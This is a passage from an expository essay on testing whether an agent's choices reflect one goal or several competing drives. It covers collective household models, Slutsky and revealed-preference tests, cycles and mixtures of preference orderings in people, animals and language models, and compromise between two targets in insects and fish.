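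Other changes in Britain in those years may also have affected what people spent on clothes. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, a reply with the same main title, found that spending on women's clothing also rose relative to men's among childless couples, who neither gained nor lost from the reform. If, for example, women's clothing gained five percentage points among parents and four among childless couples, the reform could explain only about one of the five. Hotchkiss considered several explanations but could not rule out either bargaining or pooling. Later research on a wider range of goods found no similar shifts among childless couples, so the dispute is partly about how spending changed in this comparison group.

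Even a shift confined to parents could come from a single decision-maker who feels that money called child benefit should go on children. That would explain the shift towards children's clothing, though not so easily the shift towards women's. A government could distinguish between the two explanations by paying the same benefit, under the same name, to mothers in some randomly chosen families and to fathers in others.

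### How purchases respond to prices

Another test needs no reform, only changes in prices. When coffee becomes dearer, a household buys different amounts of coffee and tea, partly because coffee is now a worse bargain and partly because the household is poorer. The *Slutsky matrix* isolates the first effect. If $x_i$ is the amount the household buys of good $i$, $p_j$ the price of good $j$ and $m$ total spending, each entry is

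$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j} + x_j\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial m}.$$

The second term gives back the purchasing power that the price rise took away.

For a single utility maximiser this matrix is symmetric. Raising the price of coffee by a penny changes the amount of tea bought by as much as raising the price of tea by a penny changes the amount of coffee bought. This follows from the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, $e$. Raising the price of good $i$ by a penny raises $e$ by a penny for every unit bought, so the amount bought equals $\partial e/\partial p_i$. Each entry of the matrix is therefore a second derivative of $e$, and the order of differentiation doesn't affect its value.

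Now suppose that prices also affect the partners' influence. Higher rents, for instance, might make it harder for one of them to threaten to leave. If $w$ is the wife's influence,

$$S_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial w}\left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial p_j} + x_j\frac{\partial w}{\partial m}\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the couple would respond if influence were held fixed. It is symmetric because the couple would then act as one person. The other part need not be symmetric, but it has a simple form because every price affects it through the same number, $w$.

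Suppose a couple buys wine, juice and chocolate, which all cost the same, and a small gain in the wife's influence leads them to buy two more units of wine, one fewer of juice and one fewer of chocolate. A higher price for wine causes such a gain, a higher price for chocolate causes an equal loss, and a higher price for juice has no effect on her influence. When the price of wine rises, the extra changes in what they buy are therefore two more units of wine, one fewer of juice and one fewer of chocolate. When the price of chocolate rises, they are two fewer units of wine, one more of juice and one more of chocolate, and when the price of juice rises, there are none.

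| Good bought | When wine gets dearer | When juice gets dearer | When chocolate gets dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Juice | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chocolate | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A higher chocolate price reduces wine purchases by two, but a higher wine price reduces chocolate purchases by only one, so symmetry fails. Every column of the matrix is still a multiple of the first, which means the matrix has rank one. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, showed that a condition of this kind holds whenever the members' decisions are efficient, however they reach them. For $K$ members, the Slutsky matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank at most $K-1$, because the influence of all members but one determines the influence of the last.

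An observer sees only the total, $S$, but can cancel the symmetric part by subtracting the transpose of $S$ from $S$. For two efficient partners, the resulting matrix has rank at most two. The test needs at least five goods, because with four or fewer, any household passes if it spends its whole budget and buys the same goods when prices and income rise in proportion.

Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to Canadian household surveys. Singles passed the symmetry test, while couples failed it but passed the rank test for two people. If couples had failed symmetry because people buy out of habit or take a high price as a sign of quality, we would expect singles to fail too. However, the tests require the researcher to assume an equation for demand, and a poor choice can make a correct theory look wrong.

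### A test without equations

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, derived a test that uses only prices and quantities and extends a rule for one person. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they must like A at least as much as B, so they should not buy B at other prices when A would have cost less. If they do, no single utility function that places a positive value on more of each good can explain their choices. The rule also covers chains of comparisons among more than two baskets.

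If two people choose A over B, this shows only that at least one of them likes A at least as much as B. Some records of choices are still impossible for an efficient couple, as in this example with three goods.

| Week | Prices (£) | Amounts bought | Cost of the basket (£) | Cost of the other two baskets together (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 44 | 40 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 1 | 2, 8, 2 | 44 | 40 |
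| 3 | 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 8 | 44 | 40 |

Each partner has a favourite among the three baskets, given how the couple shared each one. With only two partners, at least one basket is nobody's favourite. In the week they bought that basket, they could have bought both favourites instead and had £4 left, and both would have been better off. Three people could have made these purchases if a different person controlled the money each week. Cherchye and colleagues' supplement to the 2007 paper extends the test to larger households.

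In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), the same three economists applied both tests to Russian survey data from 1994 to 2003. They had eight observations of each household and divided its purchases into 21 kinds of goods. They tested every household separately, so differences in taste between households could not affect the result. All 108 singles passed the test for one decision-maker. Of the 148 couples, 31 failed that test, but none failed the test for two decision-makers.

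The researchers also checked how often simulated couples who spent their money at random would fail the tests. Only 12.6 per cent of them failed the test for one decision-maker, a lower rate than among real couples. This suggests that real couples' purchases follow some systematic pattern, though bargaining need not be the cause. The survey covered one week in each round, so a couple that stocked up on meat in one round and bought clothes in the next might fail even with stable tastes. But singles stock up too, and none of them failed.

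The couples' success on the test for two is much less informative. One version of the collective model lets either partner control all the money on any occasion. If every couple in the sample had spent at random, there would have been a 92.5 per cent chance that they all passed this version, and the general model is at least as permissive. A stricter, more informative version gives one partner 40 per cent of the budget and the other 60. The partners can swap shares between observations, but the split stays the same. All 148 couples passed, which would happen less than 4 per cent of the time if they spent at random.

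Most of the failures were also small. When the researchers let the partners' shares be 49.5 and 50.5 per cent instead of equal, 12 of the 31 couples that had failed now passed. With shares of 47 and 53 per cent, 26 passed. Cherchye and colleagues interpret the failures as shifts in bargaining power, because they found no sign in the singles' results that individual tastes changed. Small errors in the prices, which were regional averages, could cause similar failures. Recording what each couple paid would show how many of the 31 still fail.

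### One shopper with two selves

The Russian singles each passed as one decision-maker, but a person living alone may still have several drives. In *A New Year, a New You?*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2017) applied the collective model to individuals whose diets varied considerably over time. They found that each person's food purchases fitted a compromise between a healthy self and an unhealthy self, each with consistent preferences. The balance between the selves can shift in this model, which is almost the same as the competing-drives account.

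Changes in prices, budgets, advertising and weather explain some of the variation without any second self. The estimated share was about a quarter in a 2019 draft and about a fifth in the version published in 2020. The rest could come from a struggle over self-control, but it could also come from visitors, illness or a week of late nights at work, which would change what one person with fixed values should buy. A diary of such events would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know how often random purchases would pass the test for two selves, since they easily pass the one for couples.

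### Budgets for an artificial agent

A researcher could give a language model a grant to divide among five or more causes, and vary the cost of helping one person through each cause. The model can choose under hundreds of different price lists without remembering earlier ones, so stocking up at low prices would not distort its choices. *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights* (Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock, 2011) reports a comparable experiment in which pairs of people had to agree on how to spend a joint budget on wine, orange juice and M&Ms.

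None of these household studies tested an AI system, but Yiting Chen and colleagues applied the simpler test for one decision-maker to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023). They found its spending largely consistent with utility maximisation in each of four areas, though the degree of consistency depended on how the task was worded. Each task involved only two goods, so these records could not have failed the collective test, which requires at least three goods for any record to fail.

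Income pooling is harder to test in a network because its drives have no separate incomes. The researcher needs an intervention that changes the drives' influence without changing the value of the goods. A steering vector might do this, but it might also change what a single goal values. Using several interventions would help. If an agent has two drives and each intervention slightly changes only the balance between them, all the interventions should alter its spending in the same proportions, for the same reason that the columns in the wine table are multiples of each other. Suppose one earlier conversation cuts spending on wine by £4 and adds £2 each to juice and chocolate. Another conversation that cuts wine by £2 should then add £1 to each. A single-goal agent could also show this pattern if both conversations changed one belief, such as how harmful wine is, so the researcher should measure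 that belief separately.

The assumption of efficiency may not hold for drives. Taking turns, as Ainslie's interests do, is compatible with efficiency, since whichever drive is in control gets what it wants. But a tern that preens when it could be sitting on its eggs or escaping seems to serve neither drive, so an agent like that could have exactly two drives and still fail the test for two efficient ones. Economists have studied couples who similarly fail to cooperate. *Demand Properties in Household Nash Equilibrium* notes that efficiency is not a property of models in which partners act separately, and Lechene and Preston (2000) derived the rank of the departure from symmetry when each partner decides alone how much to contribute to shared goods. A researcher who suspects that drives block each other would have to derive the equivalent result for that case.

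Language models also answer somewhat randomly, and the test on raw purchases doesn't allow for error. To address this, a researcher could create the equivalent of the singles and couples by training some networks to follow one known utility function and others to follow two with shifting weights. Both groups would then get the same price lists as the model under study. If the single-goal networks often failed the test for one decision-maker, a failure by the model would be only weak evidence that it has competing drives.

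## Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose an animal chooses site A over B, B over C, and C over A. No fixed set of values for the three sites fits this pattern. But a committee can easily vote this way even if every member ranks the options consistently, and so could a set of drives.

### How consistent drives make a cycle

Let three drives score the sites as follows.

| Drive | Site A | Site B | Site C |
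|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Warmth | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An animal's preferences can run in a circle even if each of its drives ranks the options consistently. For example, a food drive might rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, while a safety drive ranks them B, C, A and a warmth drive ranks them C, A, B. If the majority of drives decides each choice between two options, the animal will choose A over B (food and warmth), B over C (food and safety) and C over A (safety and warmth).

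A fixed weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because it gives each site one total, which ranks them in a single order. With equal weights, the sites above all total 6, so the animal would be indifferent between them. A vote produces a cycle because it counts only which site each drive prefers, not by how much.

The drives can produce a cycle even if they have unequal numbers of votes. A beats B unless the safety drive alone has more than half the votes, B beats C unless the warmth drive does, and C beats A unless the food drive does. So the cycle appears whenever no drive has a majority. Two drives can't produce a cycle by voting, because the one with more votes always wins, but they can if their weights change from one pair of options to the next.

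### Telling a cycle from noise

Most agents don't choose the same way every time, so researchers have to work with probabilities. Suppose the three drives take turns at random instead of voting, and each controls a third of the choices. This is called a *mixture of orderings*. The animal picks A over B whenever food or warmth is in control, which has probability 2/3. The other two links of the cycle also have probability 2/3, so the three probabilities sum to 2.

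No mixture can do better. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so each ranking contributes at most 2 to the sum, and an average of such numbers can't exceed 2:

$$P(A,B)+P(B,C)+P(C,A)\le 2.$$

$P(A,B)$ is the probability of choosing A over B. If $P(A,B)$, $P(B,C)$ and $P(C,A)$ are all above 2/3, no mixture of orderings can explain them. If drives that vote without error produce this circle, each probability is 1 and the sum is 3.

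A *single noisy ordering* has to meet a stricter condition. Suppose every option has a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more often the agent picks the better option. If the agent picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is the sum of two gaps, so the agent must pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. In general, whenever $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least ½,

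$$P(A,C)\ge\max\{P(A,B),\,P(B,C)\}.$$

This is *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that $P(A,C)$ be at least ½, so that the agent's majority choices fit one ranking.

| $P(A,B)$ | $P(B,C)$ | $P(C,A)$ | Majority choices fit one ranking | Single noisy ordering possible | Mixture possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | No | No | Yes |
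| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No | No | No |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |

The strong condition assumes that noise affects every option equally. Suppose instead that A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise whose variance is 0.25 for A and B but 3.75 for C. The agent then picks A over B 92 per cent of the time and B over C 69 per cent, but A over C only 84 per cent. This violates the strong condition, although the agent has one ranking and no second drive. These preferences don't form a cycle, so a cycle is better evidence against a single ranking than a violation of the strong condition alone.

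Passing the mixture test doesn't prove that an agent is consistent either. An agent that followed the cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option in each pair 50 per cent of the time. The links would then sum to 1.5, and the agent would pass.

### Cycles in people and animals

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of \$4.00. Each step improved the odds by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Several of the students mostly chose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, but the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends of the range. Tversky had selected these students for a tendency to choose this way.

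Two drives could produce this cycle if a drive to win something had little influence when the odds looked alike. But a single goal might also produce it. Tversky showed the odds as slices of a wheel, without numbers, so a student who wanted only to win as much as possible on average might have missed a small difference in the slices while easily seeing the difference in prizes. Testing whether the students could tell apart wheels with similar odds would help to separate the two explanations.

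In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reanalysed experiments of this kind and pointed out that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having intransitive preferences. For example, someone who follows each link of a three-link cycle 60 per cent of the time may be switching between consistent rankings, because the three probabilities sum to 1.8 and such switching can produce a sum of up to 2. The researchers found that a mixture of this kind fits the data from many studies designed to elicit cycles. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. The two findings are compatible because a mixture of consistent rankings can also produce such violations.

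The reanalysis weakens the evidence for cycles but not the case for several drives, because drives that take turns also produce a mixture. A single goal could produce one too, if the person's beliefs or needs fluctuated between choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the mixture test to people with damage to a region at the front of the brain. Their choices were unusually changeable but not cyclic, so instability alone does not show that preferences are cyclic.

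Clear cycles also seem rare in animals, though Sharoni Shafir reported some in *Intransitivity of Preferences in Honey Bees* (1994), where bees made intransitive choices among artificial flowers that differed in depand amount of nectar. He took this as evidence that bees compare flowers with each other instead of giving each one its own value. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports that female cichlid fish ranked large, medium and small males consistently. A recent review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce but notes that mixing different motivations in one test may cause them.

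Inconsistent choices may also come from the senses. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how a tiny worm chooses between smells, traces them to single sensory neurons. If the smell of B makes A harder to detect, the worm may turn away from A without any competing drive.

### A cycle that serves one goal

John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in *Natural Selection Can Favour "Irrational" Behaviour* (2014) that an animal can make circular choices while maximising its rate of food intake. This can happen because an option it passes up may soon disappear, or a better one may come back, so each choice also affects what the animal is likely to find next.

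Options that disappear can cause a cycle, as in a case with three fruits. The animal wants only to eat as much as possible, and fruit C contains more food than fruit A.

| Fruit | Minutes needed to eat it | Minutes before a rival takes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

When the choice is between A and B, the animal should eat A first, because B will still be there four minutes later, but A would be gone before it finished B. Between B and C, it should eat B first for the same reason. Between A and C, it can eat only one, so it should take C, which is larger. It therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, and no other behaviour would get it more food.

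An experimenter can test this explanation by removing the unchosen option as soon as the animal decides, over enough trials for the animal to learn that the option won't return. If the cycle disappears, the animal was probably planning ahead. If the cycle persists, competing drives become more likely, though it could still come from an old habit of planning for the option to return.

### Several orderings in language models

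Language models can answer thousands of one-off questions about described outcomes, with no food supply to plan for. Researchers have usually treated the cycles in their answers as random error around one ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 50 items in each of four tasks:

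- choosing the funnier of two jokes;
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should kill, based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars;
- choosing the city with the larger population;
- choosing the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. The researchers replaced the options' labels with random letters so that a bias towards the letter "A" or "B" could not favour one item.

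They then measured how much the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the result with simulated choices from a single noisy ordering. The simulations used the best-fitting rising curve to predict the probability of choosing one item over another from the gap between their overall win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices violated transitivity more than noise could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately.

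The violations varied greatly in size. The average shortfall beyond noise was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. The simulations assumed equal noise for every item, while Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so this result does not refute the model they fitted.

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each choice, the model in effect draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the scores $\theta_k$ that this ordering gives the items:

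$$P_k(i,j)=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}.$$

They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k)$, which counts each rarely used ordering as less than one. For the human answers to the moral dilemmas, orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent give an effective number of about 2.6. The ordering with the largest weight spares children and pregnant women, and the second spares people of high status. Since those answers came from many people, the orderings may just describe different groups of respondents.

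The researchers checked whether the extra orderings were just fitting chance variation by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But the number of orderings did not closely follow the size of the violations.

| Model and task | Average shortfall beyond noise (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
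|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, city populations | 1.7 | 2.18 |

OLMo's choices about half-lives violated strong transitivity almost as badly as DeepSeek-R1's moral choices did, but the fitted mixture used only one ordering for them. Drives taking turns should have required more than one, so something else, possibly unequal noise, must cause at least some of the violations. The highest counts of orderings are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

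### Several orderings without competing values

A model can have several orderings even when no values compete, as when it compares the populations of two cities. Four of the seven models had an effective number of orderings between 2.18 and 4.86 on that task, and four had more than one ordering for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1's main ordering placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, forty-first, but two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent placed it third.

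Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the "value pluralism" they see in the moral dilemmas. The distinction seems reasonable, but it is based on the tasks' subject matter, not the fitted orderings, which look much the same in both. A model whose only goal was to answer correctly would show several orderings if it sometimes recalled Denver as huge and sometimes as small. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to save the most years of life might choose differently between an executive and an athlete because its guesses about how long they would live varied.

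Researchers could distinguish missing knowledge from competing drives by supplying the facts. If the prompt included each city's population, the extra orderings should disappear. Researchers could then state each person's age and life expectancy in the moral dilemmas. Any orderings that remained would more likely reflect competing drives, particularly if a conversation about one value made the model use one ordering more often.

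### Choices that fit no mixture

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reached almost the opposite result. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

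They did not sample answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes anything, so they read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the start of the reply. They then tested each set against three standards:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted one ranking.
- In 8 sets, the model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.
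- In 13 sets, some mixture of rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities. (The limit on the three links is enough to test for a mixture of up to five options, but with seven the researchers had to search all 5,040 possible rankings.)

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with majority choices that fitted one ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. No set from Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that models sample from several consistent rankings.

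The figure of 13 sets may overstate how badly mixtures fail. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each. Under a mixture, it must pick A over C with probability at least 0.98, so a model at 0.97 would fail even though it follows one ranking almost perfectly. Because the researchers read the probabilities directly, they made no allowance for sampling error. At least three of the eight sets that met the 0.9 standard failed the mixture test. Reporting how far each set was from the nearest mixture would show how many failures were this small.

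The figure of 36 sets may be misleading in the other direction. If the seven principles always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking without weighing any principle. When the researchers swapped the two situations in every pair, Llama 4's ranking at the fifth level of severity almost reversed, with sanctity moving from worst violation to mildest. Both rankings count among the 36. Models gave the same complete ranking in both orders in only 2 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, and both were from GPT-5.2.

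### Why the two studies disagree

"Random utility" refers to different models in the two studies. Chawla and colleagues use it for a model in which each option has a fixed score with independent noise, so in rejecting it they reject a single noisy ordering. Wasson and colleagues test a general version in which the utilities can vary together in any way, which is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues therefore reject "random utility" in favour of a mixture, the kind of model that Wasson and colleagues reject.

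The studies also test for a single ranking in different ways. The 36 sets pass the weak condition, while Chawla and colleagues tested the strong one. A model that picks A over C less often than A over B can pass the weak condition but fail the strong one, so a 60 per cent success rate on the weak condition does not contradict Chawla and colleagues' result.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
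|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, some of which reason first | Five widely used models, all with reasoning off |
| Items | 50 in each of four tasks | Seven principles at six levels of severity |
| Measurement | Repeated written answers | Probabilities of the first token |
| Prompts | Four wordings and both orders, pooled for the mixture | One wording, with each order tested separately |
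| Test of the mixture | Better prediction than a single ordering | Exact fit to the probabilities |

Pooling choices can make them look more like a mixture. If the links of a cycle sum to 2.4 in one order and 1.2 in the other, their average of 1.8 passes the test for a mixture, even though 2.4 alone fails. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture, including Gemini, although none of Gemini's sets fitted one separately. So the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found could partly reflect different wordings or positions, but their rejection of a single noisy ordering held within fixed conditions.

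Their mixture can also be wrong and still predict better than a single ordering. They didn't check whether the links in their data summed to more than 2. Running that check within each wording and order, allowing for sampling error, would make the two studies easier to compare. It would also help to give the same models both sets of questions with reasoning switched on and off, since models that can reason before answering sometimes reach different conclusions.

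### Better outcomes that win less often

*Incoherent Values?* describes another way to find cycles. The researchers turned 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "value ladders", each with seven versions from worst to best. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the same person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average.

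The models then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. A better step should win at least as often against the same alternative as a worse one. On average, the win rate rose or stayed level from each step to the next in only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show GLM-4.5 choosing between human happiness and saving an alligator's life. Happiness won less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

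The limit on mixtures also applies here, so the three links can sum to no more than 2. If a model picks the fourth step over the third 97 per cent of the time, the fourth step's win rate against the alligator can be at most 3 percentage points below the third's. A larger fall rules out both a mixture and a single noisy ordering. It also rules out voting drives that all prefer more happiness, because every drive that favoured the third step over the alligator would favour the fourth step too.

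Random error probably doesn't explain most of the falls, since the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. The weights of the drives might change with the pair being compared, but the wording of the steps may also matter. The fourth step is the original short sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", while the others are longer and more elaborate. A model with one goal might infer something from the extra words, or respond less to the plain sentence because it is less vivid. A ladder of seven sentences of varying length, all describing the same amount of happiness, would show how much of the effect comes from wording.

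Scores varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest, at 80.1 per cent. But its average win rates were notably flat from the bottom of the ladder to the top, and a flat sequence passes the test. A model that chose the alligator every time would get a perfect score. Switching on reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent.

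The largest gap was between two versions of GLM-4.5. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10.1 per cent, while the version with further training scored 79.5 per cent without reasoning. The researchers take this as strong evidence that a base model is a mixture of many personas and that later training selects among them. But if every persona preferred more happiness to less, a mixture of them would still choose each better step at least as often as the one below it. The base model's score therefore supports the researchers' view only if many of its personas rank the steps of the ladder differently.

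The base model's result may also be lower because the researchers scored it from the probabilities it gave to each answer, while the other models gave written answers. If these probabilities vary smoothly, the base model would rarely have level stretches, and even the smallest dip would count as a failure. The direction of its preferences is also unclear. An appendix describes a strong trend in the wrong direction, but in another of the paper's tests, 87.4 per cent of the base model's sequences had a reliable upward trend. Scoring both versions in the same way, and asking the base model to compare steps within a ladder, would help explain the gap.

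### Changing the balance of votes

An experimenter who suspects that an animal's drives vote can look for a cycle and also test how its choices change when one drive gets stronger. In the example with three sites, the animal chooses C over A only while the food drive has less than half the votes. If the experimenter makes it hungry enough to give food a majority, it should switch to choosing A over C but still choose A over B and B over C. Giving safety a majority instead should reverse only the choice between A and B, and giving warmth a majority should reverse only the choice between B and C.

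The same test would work on a language model, using three charities that each do best on a different value and an earlier conversation that strengthens one of those values. The experimenter should use several wordings, present each pair in both orders, and check that the model makes each choice in the original cycle more than 2/3 of the time in every condition. A habit of favouring one position might produce the original cycle, but then there would be no reason to expect strengthening a value to reverse one particular choice. The experimenter should also check that the conversation did not change the model's beliefs about what each charity achieves.

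## Compromise or winner-take-all between two attractive targets

In most of the tests so far, the agent had to take one whole option or another. Many agents can also do something in between, such as dividing their time between two places or walking towards the gap between them. An agent that finds two targets attractive may therefore compromise, with an act that partly serves both attractions, or it may pursue one target fully and ignore the other. (In the compromise effect in consumer choice, by contrast, the middle option is a product that someone else put on the menu.)

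Whether an agent compromises between two attractive targets or pursues only one depends mainly on how the payoff from each target grows with the effort the agent puts into it, so compromise does not by itself show that the agent has two drives.

### Why the shape of the payoffs matters

Suppose an animal spends a share $x$ of its day at a berry patch and the remaining $1-x$ at a pond. If the payoff from each place is the square root of the time spent there, the total is

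$$\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}.$$

Suppose an animal spends a fraction $x$ of its day in one place and the rest in another, and the benefit from each place is the square root of the time spent there. The total benefit, $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}$, is 1 if the animal spends the whole day in one place and about 1.41 if it divides the day equally. The first hour in each place brings more benefit than the last, so the animal should visit both. If the benefit from each place is instead the square of the time, perhaps because the animal has to dig for hours before it reaches anything good, the total is $x^2+(1-x)^2$. This is 1 if the animal spends the whole day in one place but only 0.5 if it divides the day equally, so it should stay in one place.

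This result doesn't depend on the number of drives. When returns diminish, an animal with separate, equally weighted drives for food and water would divide its day between them, and so would an animal that wanted only food and had two berry patches that yielded less the longer it picked. For any payoff function $f$, the total $f(x)+f(1-x)$ has zero slope at the equal split and a second derivative there of $2f''(1/2)$. The equal split is therefore a peak when returns diminish and a trough when they increase.

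The shape of the payoffs affects how easily an observer can detect a change in the weights of two drives. Let berries have weight $w_1$ and water $w_2$. If each payoff grows with the square root of the time spent, the best share of time for berries is $w_1^2/(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, so raising $w_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering $w_2$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises that share from 50 to 69 per cent. If each payoff grows with the square of the time spent, the animal spends the whole day at the berries once $w_1$ passes 0.5, so raising $w_1$ from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing. A task with diminishing returns is therefore better for detecting shifting weights, because even a small shift changes how the animal divides its time.

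### Animals that head for the gap

Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, put fruit flies and desert locusts in a virtual white landscape containing two identical black pillars. Both species tend to approach tall dark objects, which may be places to land. Most of the insects that reached a pillar began by heading for the gap between the two. When the pillars appeared about 110 degrees apart to a fly, or about 90 degrees apart to a locust, the insect turned sharply towards one of them, apparently at random. With three pillars, the insects chose twice, first ruling out one of the outer pillars and then picking between the other two. About 30 per cent of the insects went straight to a pillar from the start.

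Young zebrafish, which like to swim with others, behaved similarly behind two virtual fish. A real fish swam between them when they were close together and followed one when they were farther apart. In another test, with three virtual fish, two swam 3 centimetres apart and the third swam 9 centimetres from the nearer one. The real fish treated the close pair as one target, and spent about as much time behind the pair as behind the third fish.

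The researchers explain these patterns with a model made of many simple units, each representing the direction of one target. Two units whose directions differ by an angle $\theta$ affect each other with strength

$$J=\cos\!\left(\pi\left(\frac{|\theta|}{\pi}\right)^{\nu}\right).$$

They excite each other when $J$ is positive and inhibit each other when it is negative. The number $\nu$ determines how similar the directions must be for excitation. Excitation changes to inhibition when the directions differ by 90 degrees if $\nu$ is 1, and by 45 degrees if $\nu$ is 0.5.

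The simulated animal moves in the average direction of its active units. From far away, both targets lie in nearly the same direction, so the two groups of units excite each other and the animal heads between the targets. The angle between the targets widens as the animal approaches, until the groups inhibit each other strongly enough that a small random advantage lets one suppress the other. The animal then turns towards the winning group's target. The angle between the targets at which it turns depends on $\nu$ and on where the animal started.

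These groups of units represent places rather than competing drives. Because the pillars were identical, an insect with a single drive to find a perch could have produced both the compromise and the later commitment.

This route is longer than going straight to a pillar, but it may serve a single goal if it helps the insect choose the better perch. If the pillars start 60 degrees apart, a fly that keeps to the middle until they are 110 degrees apart travels about 13 per cent farther than one that goes straight to a pillar. A locust that turns at 90 degrees travels about 7 per cent farther. An insect that wanted any perch as soon as possible would be wasting effort, but one that wanted the better perch might gain by comparing them from closer up. In the model, the units become highly sensitive to small differences between targets just before the turn. Sridhar and colleagues predict that insects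 that go straight to a target decide faster but less accurately, though they had not yet tested this.

The zebrafish result also has a rival explanation. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* reproduces some of its main features with a simulated fish whose visual attention moves from one neighbour to another, so that it swims back and forth between them. A fish's average position can therefore look like a compromise even if the fish never compromises at any one moment. Sridhar and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the insects switched between targets before the turn.

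### Reaching before the target is known

Researchers have similarly disagreed about human arm movements. In *Reaching for the Unknown* (2010), Craig Chapman and colleagues asked people to reach quickly towards several possible targets, and revealed the real one only after the hand had started to move. People first reached towards the midpoint. Chapman's team took this to mean that the brain prepares a movement to each target and averages them.

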